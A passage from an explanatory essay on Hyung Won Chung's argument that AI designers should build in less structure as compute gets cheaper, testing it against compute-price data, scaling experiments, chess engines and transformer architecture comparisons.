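# Hyung Won Chung's principle: add less structure as compute grows

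## Sutton's bitter lesson and what Chung added to it

The machine-learning researcher Hyung Won Chung argues that the assumptions designers build into AI systems help when computing power is scarce but limit the systems when it is plentiful. He therefore recommends that designers build in only the assumptions that their available computing power requires, and remove them as that power grows.

Chung calls such assumptions *structure*, meaning anything a designer fixes in advance instead of leaving the system to learn it from data. He uses the word interchangeably with *inductive bias*, the field's standard term for whatever makes a learning system favour some solutions over others before it has seen any data. A translation program with a hand-written German grammar has much more structure than one that starts with only pairs of English and German sentences, though the second still has some,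 since somebody chose how it learns. *Compute* means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

Chung earned his doctorate at MIT, then worked at Google Brain and later OpenAI. Stanford's course page (2024) lists his work on T5X, the software Google used to train its language model PaLM, and on the research behind Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, two models that Google trained further on a large set of tasks phrased as instructions. In a talk he posted in July 2025, Chung named the reasoning models o1-preview and o1 and the research agent Deep Research as his main projects at OpenAI. He left for Meta's "superintelligence" team that month, according to a Wired report relayed in Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta*. The IQ.wiki encyclopedia entry *Hyung Won Chung* still listed him at Meta in May 2026.

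The principle comes from a single lecture, "Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer", which Chung gave on 11 April 2024 in CS25, Stanford's seminar on transformers. Chung's *Stanford CS25* is a video of the lecture alone. The joint video, Wei and Chung's *Stanford CS25*, also includes a talk by his OpenAI colleague Jason Wei and the audience's questions. In both, Chung warns that the talk will be "very strongly opinionated" and that he is offering a perspective without vouching for its correctness. The circulating transcript of the joint video comes from the speech-recognition program Whisper and contains errors, such as "POM" for PaLM, so the exact wording of any quotation is slightly uncertain. Chung later gave the lecture again at the University of Pennsylvania. The announcement, Turing's *Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer*, has the same abstract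 and a biography that mentions the reasoning model o1, so his work on reasoning models had evidently not changed his mind.

### Transformers in brief

Most of Chung's examples concern the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts a text into a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An operation called *attention* lets the vectors influence one another. For a pair of tokens, the network computes a dot product (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). A high value means that the tokens are closely related, so one influences the other more. A second operation then processes each token separately. The two operations make up a layer, and a transformer stacks many layers.

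*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. In an example from Wei's half of the session, a model given "Dartmouth students like to" might assign a probability of 0.6 to "drink", 0.3 to "study" and almost nothing to "zucchini". If the next word in the text is "drink", training adjusts the model to push that 0.6 towards 1. The usual measure of error, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. It is about 0.51 here and would be zero for a perfect prediction. The model learns things like what a verb is, or that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan, without being explicitly taught them, because learning them lowers the loss.

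### Sutton's essay

Chung starts from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which he calls the most important piece of writing in AI. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. He concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

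Sutton's argument rests on the cost of computation, which falls exponentially. Vastly more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways left to improve a system.

Sutton's first case is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture what people understand about the game. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 instead used special hardware to search deeply through enormous numbers of possible continuations. The researchers who had favored human knowledge objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. Sutton answers that the same thing happened in Go twenty years later.

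Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which many entrants built in human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. These statistical methods used far more computation and far less knowledge of phonetics, and they won. Deep learning later replaced them, using even less human knowledge and even more computation.

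Sutton finds one pattern in all of this. Researchers build in their own knowledge, which always helps in the short term and pleases them. Later this plateaus and even holds back progress, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search and learning. He singles out search and learning because they seem to keep improving with compute more or less indefinitely. With ten times the compute, a search program can examine more positions without any new idea from its programmers, and a learning program can train on more examples. Hand-written knowledge doesn't improve with compute in this way. It also tends to complicate a system in ways that make the general methods harder to apply, and working on it takes researchers' time away from scaling.

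Sutton's cases are more suggestive than conclusive. He chose them after the outcome was known, and none includes a measurement of how much compute it took before the built-in knowledge stopped helping. They also don't all favour the same method, since he concedes that learning played no big part in the 1997 chess program. The networks he ends with in his computer vision example still have a lot built in, notably convolution, the assumption that the same small pattern detector is useful everywhere in an image.

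### Cheap compute as the driving force

Chung puts Sutton's argument into a general method for forecasting, which is to identify the dominant force behind a change, understand it well, and project it forward. He demonstrates by dropping a pen. Gravity and air resistance both act on it, and air resistance is very complicated, but the pen is heavy enough that one can ignore air resistance and still predict the fall from Newton's laws. Chung thinks AI research, though it looks chaotic from week to week, is much more like the falling pen than people suppose, because a single force accounts for most of it.

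That force is the falling price of compute and the scaling it allows. Chung shows a chart of Sutton's that plots, on a logarithmic scale, how much computation a fixed sum buys over more than a century. He describes the growth as faster than exponential and draws from the chart the rule of thumb that the same money buys ten times as much compute every five years. He says researchers should exploit this trend rather than compete with it, because compute gets cheaper faster than they get better.

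In Chung's account, competing with it usually means teaching machines "how we think we think". The phrase is Sutton's, but the two give somewhat different reasons for distrusting the practice. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so no simple scheme a researcher writes down will cover them. Chung argues that nobody knows how human thinking works at a low level, so the researcher is modelling something he does not understand. This shortcut may produce a better score, and a publication, while the model is small. Later it restricts what the model can learn, and nobody can tell in advance how badly.

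The weak point of this argument is the comparison with the pen. We can use physics to calculate the air resistance and explain why it can be neglected. Chung has no such theory for AI. He infers that compute dominates because the price trend is strong and long, but a strong trend in one input does not by itself show that this input determines the result. Wei partly fills this gap in his half of the session by citing 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in which the loss of language models fell predictably as compute rose over seven orders of magnitude. So more compute does reliably improve prediction, at least for models of that kind. Whether it favours models with less structure is a separate question, and the price trend does not help to settle it.

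### What Chung adds

Chung says it would "obviously" be wrong to build in no structure at all, though a quick reading of *The Bitter Lesson* can suggest doing so. A method with very little structure may need so much compute before it works that waiting for it is impractical. At any given time there is a best amount of structure, and he illustrates this with performance curves that cross as compute grows. He therefore treats adding structure as a sensible response to limited compute, and credits it with much of the field's progress. His tone differs markedly from that of Sutton, who allows that built-in knowledge helps for a while but treats the whole practice as a mistake.

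In Chung's formulation, the best amount of structure depends on data, algorithms and architecture as well as compute. This brings back some of the forces he had proposed to neglect. If compute became much cheaper but good data did not become more plentiful, his formulation would not settle whether structure should be removed.

Designers who add structure because they lack compute should review it when more compute becomes available and remove what they no longer need. Chung doubts that they often do. Researchers can publish a paper on a clever addition, but removing someone else's "doesn't really get you much", so old assumptions stay in place after the reason for them has gone.

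Chung also looks for assumptions inside the learning methods themselves. Sutton mostly contrasts human knowledge with search or learning, and he ends by recommending that researchers build in only the general methods of discovery. But a neural network that learns everything from data still has an architecture and a training goal that somebody picked, and both contain assumptions. Chung's main example compares the original transformer of 2017, which has separate parts for reading and writing, with the simpler design behind GPT-3. Nobody wrote any grammar into either of them, so both fall on the learning side of Sutton's contrast.

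### Is compute still getting cheaper?

During the questions, an audience member asked how the forecast could hold if Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, was ending. Chung called Moore's law "a red herring" and said the amount of available compute was what mattered. Changes in chip design, such as the move to graphics processors (GPUs), can increase it even if transistor counts stall. He mentioned less precise arithmetic as another current source of gains, and suggested that designers could wire a settled architecture directly into the chip. He acknowledged that energy might become the next bottleneck.

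Sutton had already made the main point in 2019, when he based his argument on the falling cost of computation and treated Moore's law as one instance of it. The questioner still objected that hard-wired chips might bring a gain, but that this is not the same as exponential growth. Chung replied, half joking, that people only need to keep improving things a little until machines are better than people at designing chips. This is more a hope than an answer, so the objection still holds logically.

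Ten times in five years works out at 58 percent a year. The table compares Chung's figure with measurements from the research group Epoch AI and from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Chips | Growth in compute per dollar, per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung's rule of thumb | Computing machinery over more than a century | 58% | 5 |
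| Epoch AI, earlier study | GPUs of 2006–2021 | 33% | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | Machine-learning GPUs only | 40% | 6.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 37% | 7.2 |
| Epoch AI, latest study | AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 |

The speed of Nvidia's fastest chips in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 68.7 percent a year, and their launch prices grew by 22.7 percent. Speed per dollar, which is what matters for Chung's argument, therefore doubled every 2.2 years, slightly slower than Moore's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that GPU progress has outpaced Moore's law, which is right for speed per chip.

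Chung was right that the exponential trend has continued, but a little optimistic about its pace. His 58 percent a year lies within the uncertainty range of Epoch AI's latest estimate (36 to 66 percent) but above every central estimate in the table. Over ten years, his rate gives a hundredfold gain, while the slowest rate in the table gives about seventeenfold. At that slower rate, a useful piece of structure would stay useful for years longer.

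The growth is also uneven. Compute per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Some of the longer-run gain came from steps that are hard to repeat, which is close to what the questioner suspected. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices raised 16-bit speed about tenfold, and they describe specialisation as a way forward "at least temporarily". Memory bandwidth grew by less than 30 percent a year, so the newest chips may more often be idle while they receive data, and peak speed overstates what a model can use.

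Chung's rule also assumes constant spending, but AI developers have not held theirs constant. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the compute demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months. At Epoch AI's latest rate, the compute a dollar buys doubles about every twenty months, so cheaper chips can explain at most half of that growth. Most of the rest presumably comes from bigger budgets, which can stop growing for reasons unrelated to technology.

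Some GPU rental prices have recently risen, against the long-run decline in the price of compute. Nishball and Nanos (2026) reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chip on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 the following spring, as demand exceeded supply. Sarı tracks a broader set of posted prices in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month. Two years of shortage are a small part of a century-long trend, but they can last longer than a research project. By Chung's own reasoning, a group that rents H100s may therefore have good reason to keep some structure in its models for now.

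## Why the best amount of structure depends on compute

In the lecture recorded in Wei and Chung, Chung uses a graph of performance against compute to argue that the best amount of structure changes as compute grows. On this graph, a method with more structure does well at low compute and then levels off, because its assumptions start to limit it. A method with less structure hardly works at first, since it has to learn what was built into the other method, but it keeps improving and eventually does better. A method with even less structure starts to improve only with much more compute. The graph is a sketch and isn't based on measurements.

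A dotted line marks the compute available today. At that level, the second method already works and the third doesn't, so the second is the right choice for now. Chung says, "We cannot indefinitely wait for the most general case."

The graph also suggests why researchers neglect to remove structure, besides getting more credit for papers that add it. Chung says that what is better in the long term "almost necessarily looks worse now". A researcher who removes an assumption too early will see the score drop and put it back, and has little reason to repeat the experiment years later.

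### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and not Chung's. Let C be compute relative to today, and suppose that three methods have the following errors, in arbitrary units:

- more structure: 20 + 20/√C
- less structure: 5 + 60/√C
- least structure: 200/√C

The fixed numbers, 20 and 5, are errors that no amount of compute removes. The other terms halve each time C quadruples.

| Compute (C) | More structure | Less structure | Least structure |
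|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 65 | 200 |
| 100 | 22 | 11 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 20.2 | 5.6 | 2 |

The best method changes at two compute budgets, called the *crossover points*. The second method overtakes the first at C ≈ 7.1, and the third overtakes the second at C ≈ 784. If the same money buys ten times as much compute every five years, as Chung supposes, the crossover points are about 4.3 and 14.5 years away. At the slowest rate that Epoch AI measured, they are about 7 and 24 years away. Even at Chung's rate, a group that adopted the least structured method today would have the worst of the three for more than nine years.

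### When the curves never cross

Now suppose the errors are 40/√C with the structure and 60/√C without it. The structured method is more accurate at every budget, and the other method always needs 2.25 times as much compute to match it. The gap in error shrinks as C grows, so designers might eventually drop the structure for simplicity, but doing so would never improve accuracy.

Researchers often describe a model's error by the formula E + A/Cᵃ, where C is compute, E is the error that remains however much compute they use, and a is the *scaling exponent*, which determines how fast the rest of the error falls. Structure that helps when compute is limited typically lowers A. A less structured model overtakes it at higher compute only if the structure also raises E or lowers the exponent a. Chung's principle therefore holds only for structure that has one of these effects, and researchers have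 to measure case by case whether a given assumption does.

### Recurrent networks against transformers

One such measurement concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network widely used for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both types on the same collection of web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million. The team tuned the learning rate for each type and fitted curves to the best results from 10¹⁶ operations upwards. Both curves have the same floor, a loss of 1.9, which represents the unpredictability of the text itself.

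The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 19 percent for the transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM. This small difference compounds as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the budgets typical of 2017, the fitted curves imply that it would need about 77 times as much.

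So changing the architecture can change the exponent, as Chung's argument requires. But unlike the structured method in his graph, the LSTM did not level off, and the transformer was ahead throughout the tested range. With A values of 86.2 and 39.7, the fitted curves would cross at about (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.026) ≈ 10¹³ operations, a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit. On these figures, the better-scaling method did not look worse at any practical budget, so Chung's "almost necessarily" is too strong.

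The experiment is small, and extrapolations from it are sensitive to the gap between the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency rose 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, mostly because of the move to transformers. When they changed that gap by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also acknowledge that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

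Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found some contrary evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted statistical models to historical results and found that changes in scaling exponents had contributed very little to progress. But their fits estimate a steady rate of change in the exponents, so they might miss a single jump such as the arrival of the transformer. The controlled comparison is better evidence on this point.

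Recurrent networks have a fixed memory and favour links between nearby words. Hill (2024), in *The Bittersweet Lesson*, points out that this bias matches language, where most links are short, with a median distance of one or two words. Yet recurrent networks still perform worse than more general models. Hill's explanation suggests that even a true assumption can hold a model back. He argues that a general model learns common patterns easily because they appear often, so it doesn't need a bias towards them, and that such a bias makes the rare long-range links harder to learn.

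Most changes to the transformer itself look more like the case without a crossover. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made since 2017, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Together, the four had improved efficiency only 1.33-fold. Chung similarly told his audience that he and his colleagues had tried about 60 modifications of the transformer and found them "pretty much the same thing".

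Tay, Dehghani, Chung and colleagues (2022) found larger differences in a broader comparison, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models of ten types and concluded that the best type depends on the amount of compute. The plain transformer improved fastest with compute, though it wasn't always the best at a given size. The lightweight convolution, which lets each token draw only on its neighbours, is the clearest case of structure that scales badly. Its loss was 0.03 worse than the plain transformer's at the smallest size and 0.26 worse at the largest.

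In those results, it is harder to find a design that leads at small sizes and loses its lead at larger ones. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search that mixes convolution with attention, had a slightly lower loss than the plain transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) and a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). But the smallest Evolved Transformer also used 8 percent more compute than the plain transformer, which could explain its lead.

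### What counts as structure

Applying the principle requires judging which of two designs has less structure, and this is not always obvious. Chung's example of a design with less structure is the single-stack transformer, which uses the same parameters for the input and the output, whereas the original transformer has a separate set for each. In the questions recorded in Wei and Chung, an audience member objected that sharing parameters is itself a constraint, so the single-stack design has more structure. Chung accepted that one could see it that way and called his own view "somewhat subjective", but replied that treating input and output as different kinds of thing is a stronger assumption than treating them as one sequence.

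Both have a point, because they measure structure differently. The questioner counts what a model can represent. A model with two sets of parameters can imitate one with a shared set by making the two sets equal, but not the other way around, so by this measure sharing parameters adds structure. Chung counts what the designer has assumed about the task, so for him the separate sets are the added structure. A hand-written grammar counts as structure by either measure.

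The questioner's worry has some experimental support. Tay and colleagues tested ALBERT, a transformer that reuses the same parameters in every layer. Their version also shared parameters between the reading and writing parts. Its score on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE fell from 73.7 to 62.9 as they scaled it up. This shows that a constraint can scale badly without expressing any human theory of language. It doesn't settle the dispute about Chung's example, because reuse across layers kept even the largest ALBERT at 34 million parameters, against 738 million for the corresponding plain transformer.

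*Mixture-of-experts* models are another unclear case. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so they can have many more parameters without a matching increase in compute. When Chung was asked how long this design would last, he said it "seems quite general" and declined to say much more because he wasn't comfortable sharing details about architecture. Calling the design general is reasonable by his own measure, since it assumes little about what the experts should learn.

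The measurements give no reason to remove mixture-of-experts as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that it saves up to half the training compute, and they treat the saving as the same at every scale. They note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make the saving grow with scale. Tay and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts model improved more slowly with compute than the plain transformer, but they warn that they had scaled its largest version badly.

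This vagueness leaves the principle open to the charge that it is circular. If "structure" means whatever turns out to limit a model, the principle can never be wrong. Now that we know the transformer did better than the LSTM, it's easy to label the LSTM's memory as structure and the transformer's attention as freedom. Hill, who thinks the transformer did well partly because it lacks a bias towards short links, also treats attention as a kind of structure, calling it "a highly useful inductive bias".

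The principle avoids the charge if researchers name an assumption in advance and predict that a method without it will have a higher exponent or a lower floor. They can then fit curves to small models and check the prediction on larger ones. Chung suggests something close to this when he says he would try leaving out built-in symmetries and judge the result by some metric. But researchers would then be judging methods by their curves, and using the idea of structure only to choose which assumptions to test.

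### When data or compute per use is limited

Chung's graph has only compute on its horizontal axis, but a model may run out of data first. In the worked example, if there were too little data for further progress beyond C = 100, the middle method would remain the best however much compute was added. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared image-recognition networks with recordings from primate brains. It found that architectures with strong built-in assumptions, such as convolution, matched the brain better when training data was limited. With more data, the differences between architectures faded, but the less structured ones did not clearly become better. This supports keeping structure while data is scarce.

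Compute can also be limited each time a system runs. The essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* illustrates this with two chess programs. A chess program has limited time to choose a move, so the more computation it uses to evaluate each position, the fewer positions it can examine. Leela Chess Zero uses a large neural network that learned by playing, starting from only the rules. Stockfish uses a network hundreds of times smaller and examines far more positions. Its version 18 release notes report a speed of more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

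Stockfish is the stronger program. It beat Leela by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws, in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, and Leela failed to reach the next final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Better hardware doesn't seem to explain this. When Schröder (2026) asked in the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* whether the championship's machines favoured Stockfish, Jonathan Rosenthal replied that Stockfish's processors had a combined power rating of 720 watts, against 4,600 for Leela's graphics cards.

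According to the essay, the Stockfish team took over Leela's deep-learning techniques, shrank the network and "crushed Leela overnight". But *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, Stockfish's August 2020 announcement of the change, traces the small network to shogi, or Japanese chess. Replacing the handcrafted evaluation with this network raised Stockfish's Elo rating by more than 80 points. Stockfish had already beaten Leela in that year's May-to-July championship season, before it adopted the network.

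The developers' next changes partly fit Chung's advice. In version 16.1 they removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether, according to the Stockfish release notes. But they later added structure by designing new inputs for the network. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 drops the redundant ones and adds others for pairs of pawns, according to the notes for that release.

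Stockfish also depends on Leela, the more general program. Its developers trained its networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. The limit on compute applies while the program is playing, but during training a large, general model can do the compute-heavy learning and pass on the results. This weakens the essay's argument against Sutton. The argument is also weaker because Stockfish's main strength is search, one of the two general methods he recommends.

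Leela's developers have also removed and added structure. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes how they replaced a convolutional network, in which information needed at least seven steps to cross the board from a1 to h8, with a transformer. The new network played 270 Elo points stronger without search and used about 40 percent less compute per position. Part of that gain came from a chess-specific addition that lets the network adjust which squares influence one another as the position opens or closes. The developers estimate that this addition made the network play as if it were 50 percent larger while slowing it by only 10 percent.

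## Chung's reading of transformer history, and how it has been tested

Chung's main example is the history of the transformer, which involves three designs. The original 2017 transformer is an *encoder-decoder*, with one stack of layers for reading (the encoder) and one for writing (the decoder). An *encoder-only* model has just the reading stack. GPT-3 uses the single-stack *decoder-only* design. In the lecture recorded in Wei and Chung, he argues that the encoder-decoder contains assumptions that made sense in 2017 but are absent from the decoder-only design.

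### BERT and the benchmarks of 2018

The best-known encoder-only model is Google's BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15 percent of the tokens in each text, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. For each task, they then added a small output layer that turns the model's vectors into an answer, such as "positive" or "negative", and trained the whole network a little more.

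BERT can't write free text, and Chung counts this restriction as structure. It replaces the hard problem of producing one sequence from another with the easier one of choosing a label. Most tasks in GLUE, the main benchmark of the time, required only labels. OpenAI's first GPT, a decoder-only model, averaged 75.1 on GLUE, while a BERT of the same size averaged 79.6. Chung recalls a chaotic period when a half-point gain on GLUE was enough for a paper. But the same restriction made BERT's design unsuitable for building models that write.

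Chung grants that encoder-only models still have "some place", and their place is fairly large. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) describes them as still dominant in classification, regression and ranking. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) notes that people often use old encoder-only models because few researchers have developed new ones. Being unable to generate text is no drawback in a task that only needs a label, however cheap compute becomes.

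### From encoder-decoder to decoder-only in four steps

Chung's example is translating "That is good" into "Das ist gut". The encoder processes the English with *bidirectional attention*, in which each token can draw on tokens before and after it. The decoder writes the German with *causal attention*, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The decoder also draws on the English through a further operation called cross-attention.

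Chung turns this design into a decoder-only model in four steps:

1. Merge cross-attention into the decoder's ordinary self-attention. Both use four weight matrices of the same shapes, so one set can do both jobs.
2. Use the same parameters for the input and the output.
3. Connect matching layers. In the original, every decoder layer reads the output of the encoder's last layer. Now layer 1 reads layer 1, layer 2 reads layer 2, and so on.
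4. Make the attention over the input causal.

The German now follows the English in one sequence. Chung expects the converted model and a decoder-only model to perform the same, within noise, if trained on the same task and data, but he reports no experiment testing this.

Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tried the first step in *T5Gemma 2* (2025). They joined the decoder's own vectors X and the encoder's final vectors H into one list, [X; H], and ran a single attention operation over it. The average benchmark score fell only slightly, from 47.8 to 47.5, and the model had 6.5 percent fewer parameters. They also tried a small part of the second step, sharing only the word embeddings (the vectors a model starts from for each token), which lowered the score by 0.1 points. The other changes remove three assumptions that Chung considers out of date.

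### Separate parameters for input and output

Separate parameters for the encoder and decoder suit translation, the task used to showcase the transformer in 2017, because the encoder can specialise in English and the decoder in German. Chung finds this separation unnatural for a general model, which should combine what it learns from English and German texts instead of storing it in two places. Separate parameters also suit chat poorly, because the output of one turn becomes part of the input to the next.

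Chung knows of a case where the assumption helped. At Google, he and Wei worked on *instruction tuning*, the further training on instructions that produced Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. They spent nearly all their time on PaLM, a decoder-only model, and about three days on T5, an encoder-decoder, but T5 gained much more. Chung hypothesizes that this was because of the academic tasks they used for training. The 1,800 or so tasks had long inputs, to make them difficult, and short answers, to make them gradable, so input and output really were different kinds of text. People now mostly want longer answers, he says, so the advantage should disappear.

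The resulting models were good for their size. According to *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, an encoder-decoder with 20 billion parameters scored 49.1 after this kind of tuning, compared with 49.9 for a PaLM model with 62 billion.

But T5 may have gained more simply because it started lower. Its developers had pretrained it by *span corruption*, in which the model fills in short stretches of text that have been removed. This prepares a model poorly for answering prompts, so T5 had more to learn from instruction tuning than PaLM, which could already continue any text.

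*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later trained both designs on the same text and tuned them on an expanded version of the same instruction data. At 8 billion parameters, with a few worked examples in each prompt, tuning raised the encoder-decoder's score from 35.1 to 61.3 and the decoder-only model's from 43.4 to 59.0. The encoder-decoder gained 10.5 points more, but 8.2 of those only made up for its lower starting score, which leaves little for Chung's hypothesis to explain in this experiment.

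An earlier comparison, which Chung co-wrote, gives some support to his case against separate parameters. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), Wang, Roberts and colleagues trained each design on 168 billion tokens of text with about the same compute. The decoder-only models had about 5 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, because an encoder-decoder uses only about half its parameters on any one token. The researchers also tested a hybrid with a single stack and bidirectional attention over the input.

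Right after pretraining, the decoder-only model scored 44.2 on a set of tasks it had not trained for, the hybrid 43.5 and the encoder-decoder 39.9. Guessing would score 32.9. The hybrid and the encoder-decoder had the same training objective and both used bidirectional attention, so the 3.6-point gap between them is presumably due to the encoder-decoder's two stacks.

Instruction tuning then reversed the ranking, and an encoder-decoder pretrained by span corruption came first. The encoder-decoder pretrained to predict the next token was among the worst after the same tuning. This fits poorly with Chung's explanation of T5, because both models had the separate parameters that were supposed to suit long inputs and short answers.

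Google's T5Gemma models offer a different kind of test. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) copied a pretrained decoder-only model, Gemma 2, into both an encoder and a decoder, then trained the result on up to 2 trillion more tokens. The smaller version's score on TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual recall, fell from 60.1 to 51.2, which fits Chung's worry about splitting up knowledge. But the larger version's score fell only from 76.6 to 75.2, and the extra training may itself have caused some forgetting. After instruction tuning, both versions were better at most other tasks but worse at translation, even though translation was the task that had made separate parameters look natural.

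Separate parameters can also help when the model learns in a different way. Diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that the encoder-decoder was consistently better for them at equal compute. With blocks of 32 tokens, it reduced the compute they needed from 9.6 times that of an ordinary language model to 7.8 times. Nearly all large diffusion models are still decoder-only, a convention they inherited from ordinary language models. This fits Chung's point that old assumptions can survive by habit, except that the design kept by habit here is the simpler one.

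### Reading only the encoder's final layer

Chung argues that different layers hold different kinds of information, so a decoder whose first layer can read only the encoder's last layer may miss information held in earlier ones. In an image network, for example, early layers detect edges and late ones detect something like a cat's face. The encoder's last layer still seems a natural one for the decoder to read, because it holds the most fully processed version of the input.

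Chung has seen no harm from having every decoder layer attend to the encoder's final layer, but his experience stops at the 24 layers of T5's encoder, and he is uneasy about ten or a thousand times as many. The larger T5Gemma works well with 42 layers in each stack, which extends the range somewhat but doesn't rule out that attending to matching encoder layers would work better.

Reading only the last layer also saves memory, and that saving remains as training compute gets cheaper. While generating text, a decoder-only model stores two vectors for every token at every layer. An encoder-decoder model can discard the encoder's intermediate results and store vectors only for the decoder's layers. Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Block-Based Double Decoders* that a model with eight encoder layers and four decoder layers needs a third of the memory of a twelve-layer decoder-only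 model.

### Bidirectional attention over the input

Bidirectional attention made a large difference in 2018. Chung recalls that it raised scores on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about a passage, by perhaps 20 points. Devlin and colleagues measured a gain of about 10 points. BERT scored 87.9 with bidirectional attention and 77.8 when they trained it to read from left to right.

Much of that gain came from how BERT answers questions. It scores each token in the passage as a possible start or end of the answer, and with causal attention a token's vector contains no information about later tokens. Adding a small bidirectional network on top brought the left-to-right version back up to 84.9. A model that writes its answer after the passage is less affected, because by then it can use the whole text.

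Chung thinks scale has mostly removed the need for bidirectional attention, and that dropping it saves computation. With causal attention, the vectors for earlier tokens never change when new text arrives, so a system can store and reuse them. Suppose a conversation is 1,000 tokens long and the user adds 50. A causal model processes only the 50 new tokens. A bidirectional model has to process all 1,050, because every earlier token can now draw on the new ones. Over a conversation of 20 turns that each add 50 tokens, the causal model processes 1,000 tokens in total and the bidirectional model processes 10,500.

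This is a good argument for causal attention, but not for a single stack. Alexander and colleagues built a model with two causal stacks that can reuse stored vectors in the same way.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Chung and his colleagues tried instruction tuning with both causal and bidirectional attention and found little difference, though he calls this evidence "highly anecdotal". Wang and colleagues likewise saw no meaningful change when they switched a causal model to bidirectional attention for instruction tuning. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), a 24-layer model that plans how to synthesise molecules did slightly better with fully causal attention.

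The larger experiments at Google found the opposite. When Zhang and colleagues allowed their decoder-only models bidirectional attention over the input during instruction tuning, the average score without worked examples rose at every size:

| Parameters | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | Decoder-only, bidirectional over input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 31.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| 1 billion | 48.6 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
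| 2 billion | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 4 billion | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 8 billion | 59.7 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

The gain from bidirectional attention was 3.8 points for the smallest model and 4.8 for the largest. It should shrink as models grow if scale were making bidirectional attention unnecessary. With worked examples in the prompt, bidirectional attention helped at every size except 4 billion parameters.

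T5Gemma also reports a benefit from bidirectional attention in the encoder. With a causal encoder, the smaller version scored 4.1 points lower after pretraining and 4.7 points lower after instruction tuning, even though it had been initialized from a causal model. PaLM was much larger than any of these models, so Chung may still be right about the largest scales. But no result up to 8 billion parameters suggests that the benefit shrinks as models grow.

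Google's Gemma 3 is decoder-only, but it uses bidirectional attention within each image and causal attention everywhere else, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### The two designs across scales

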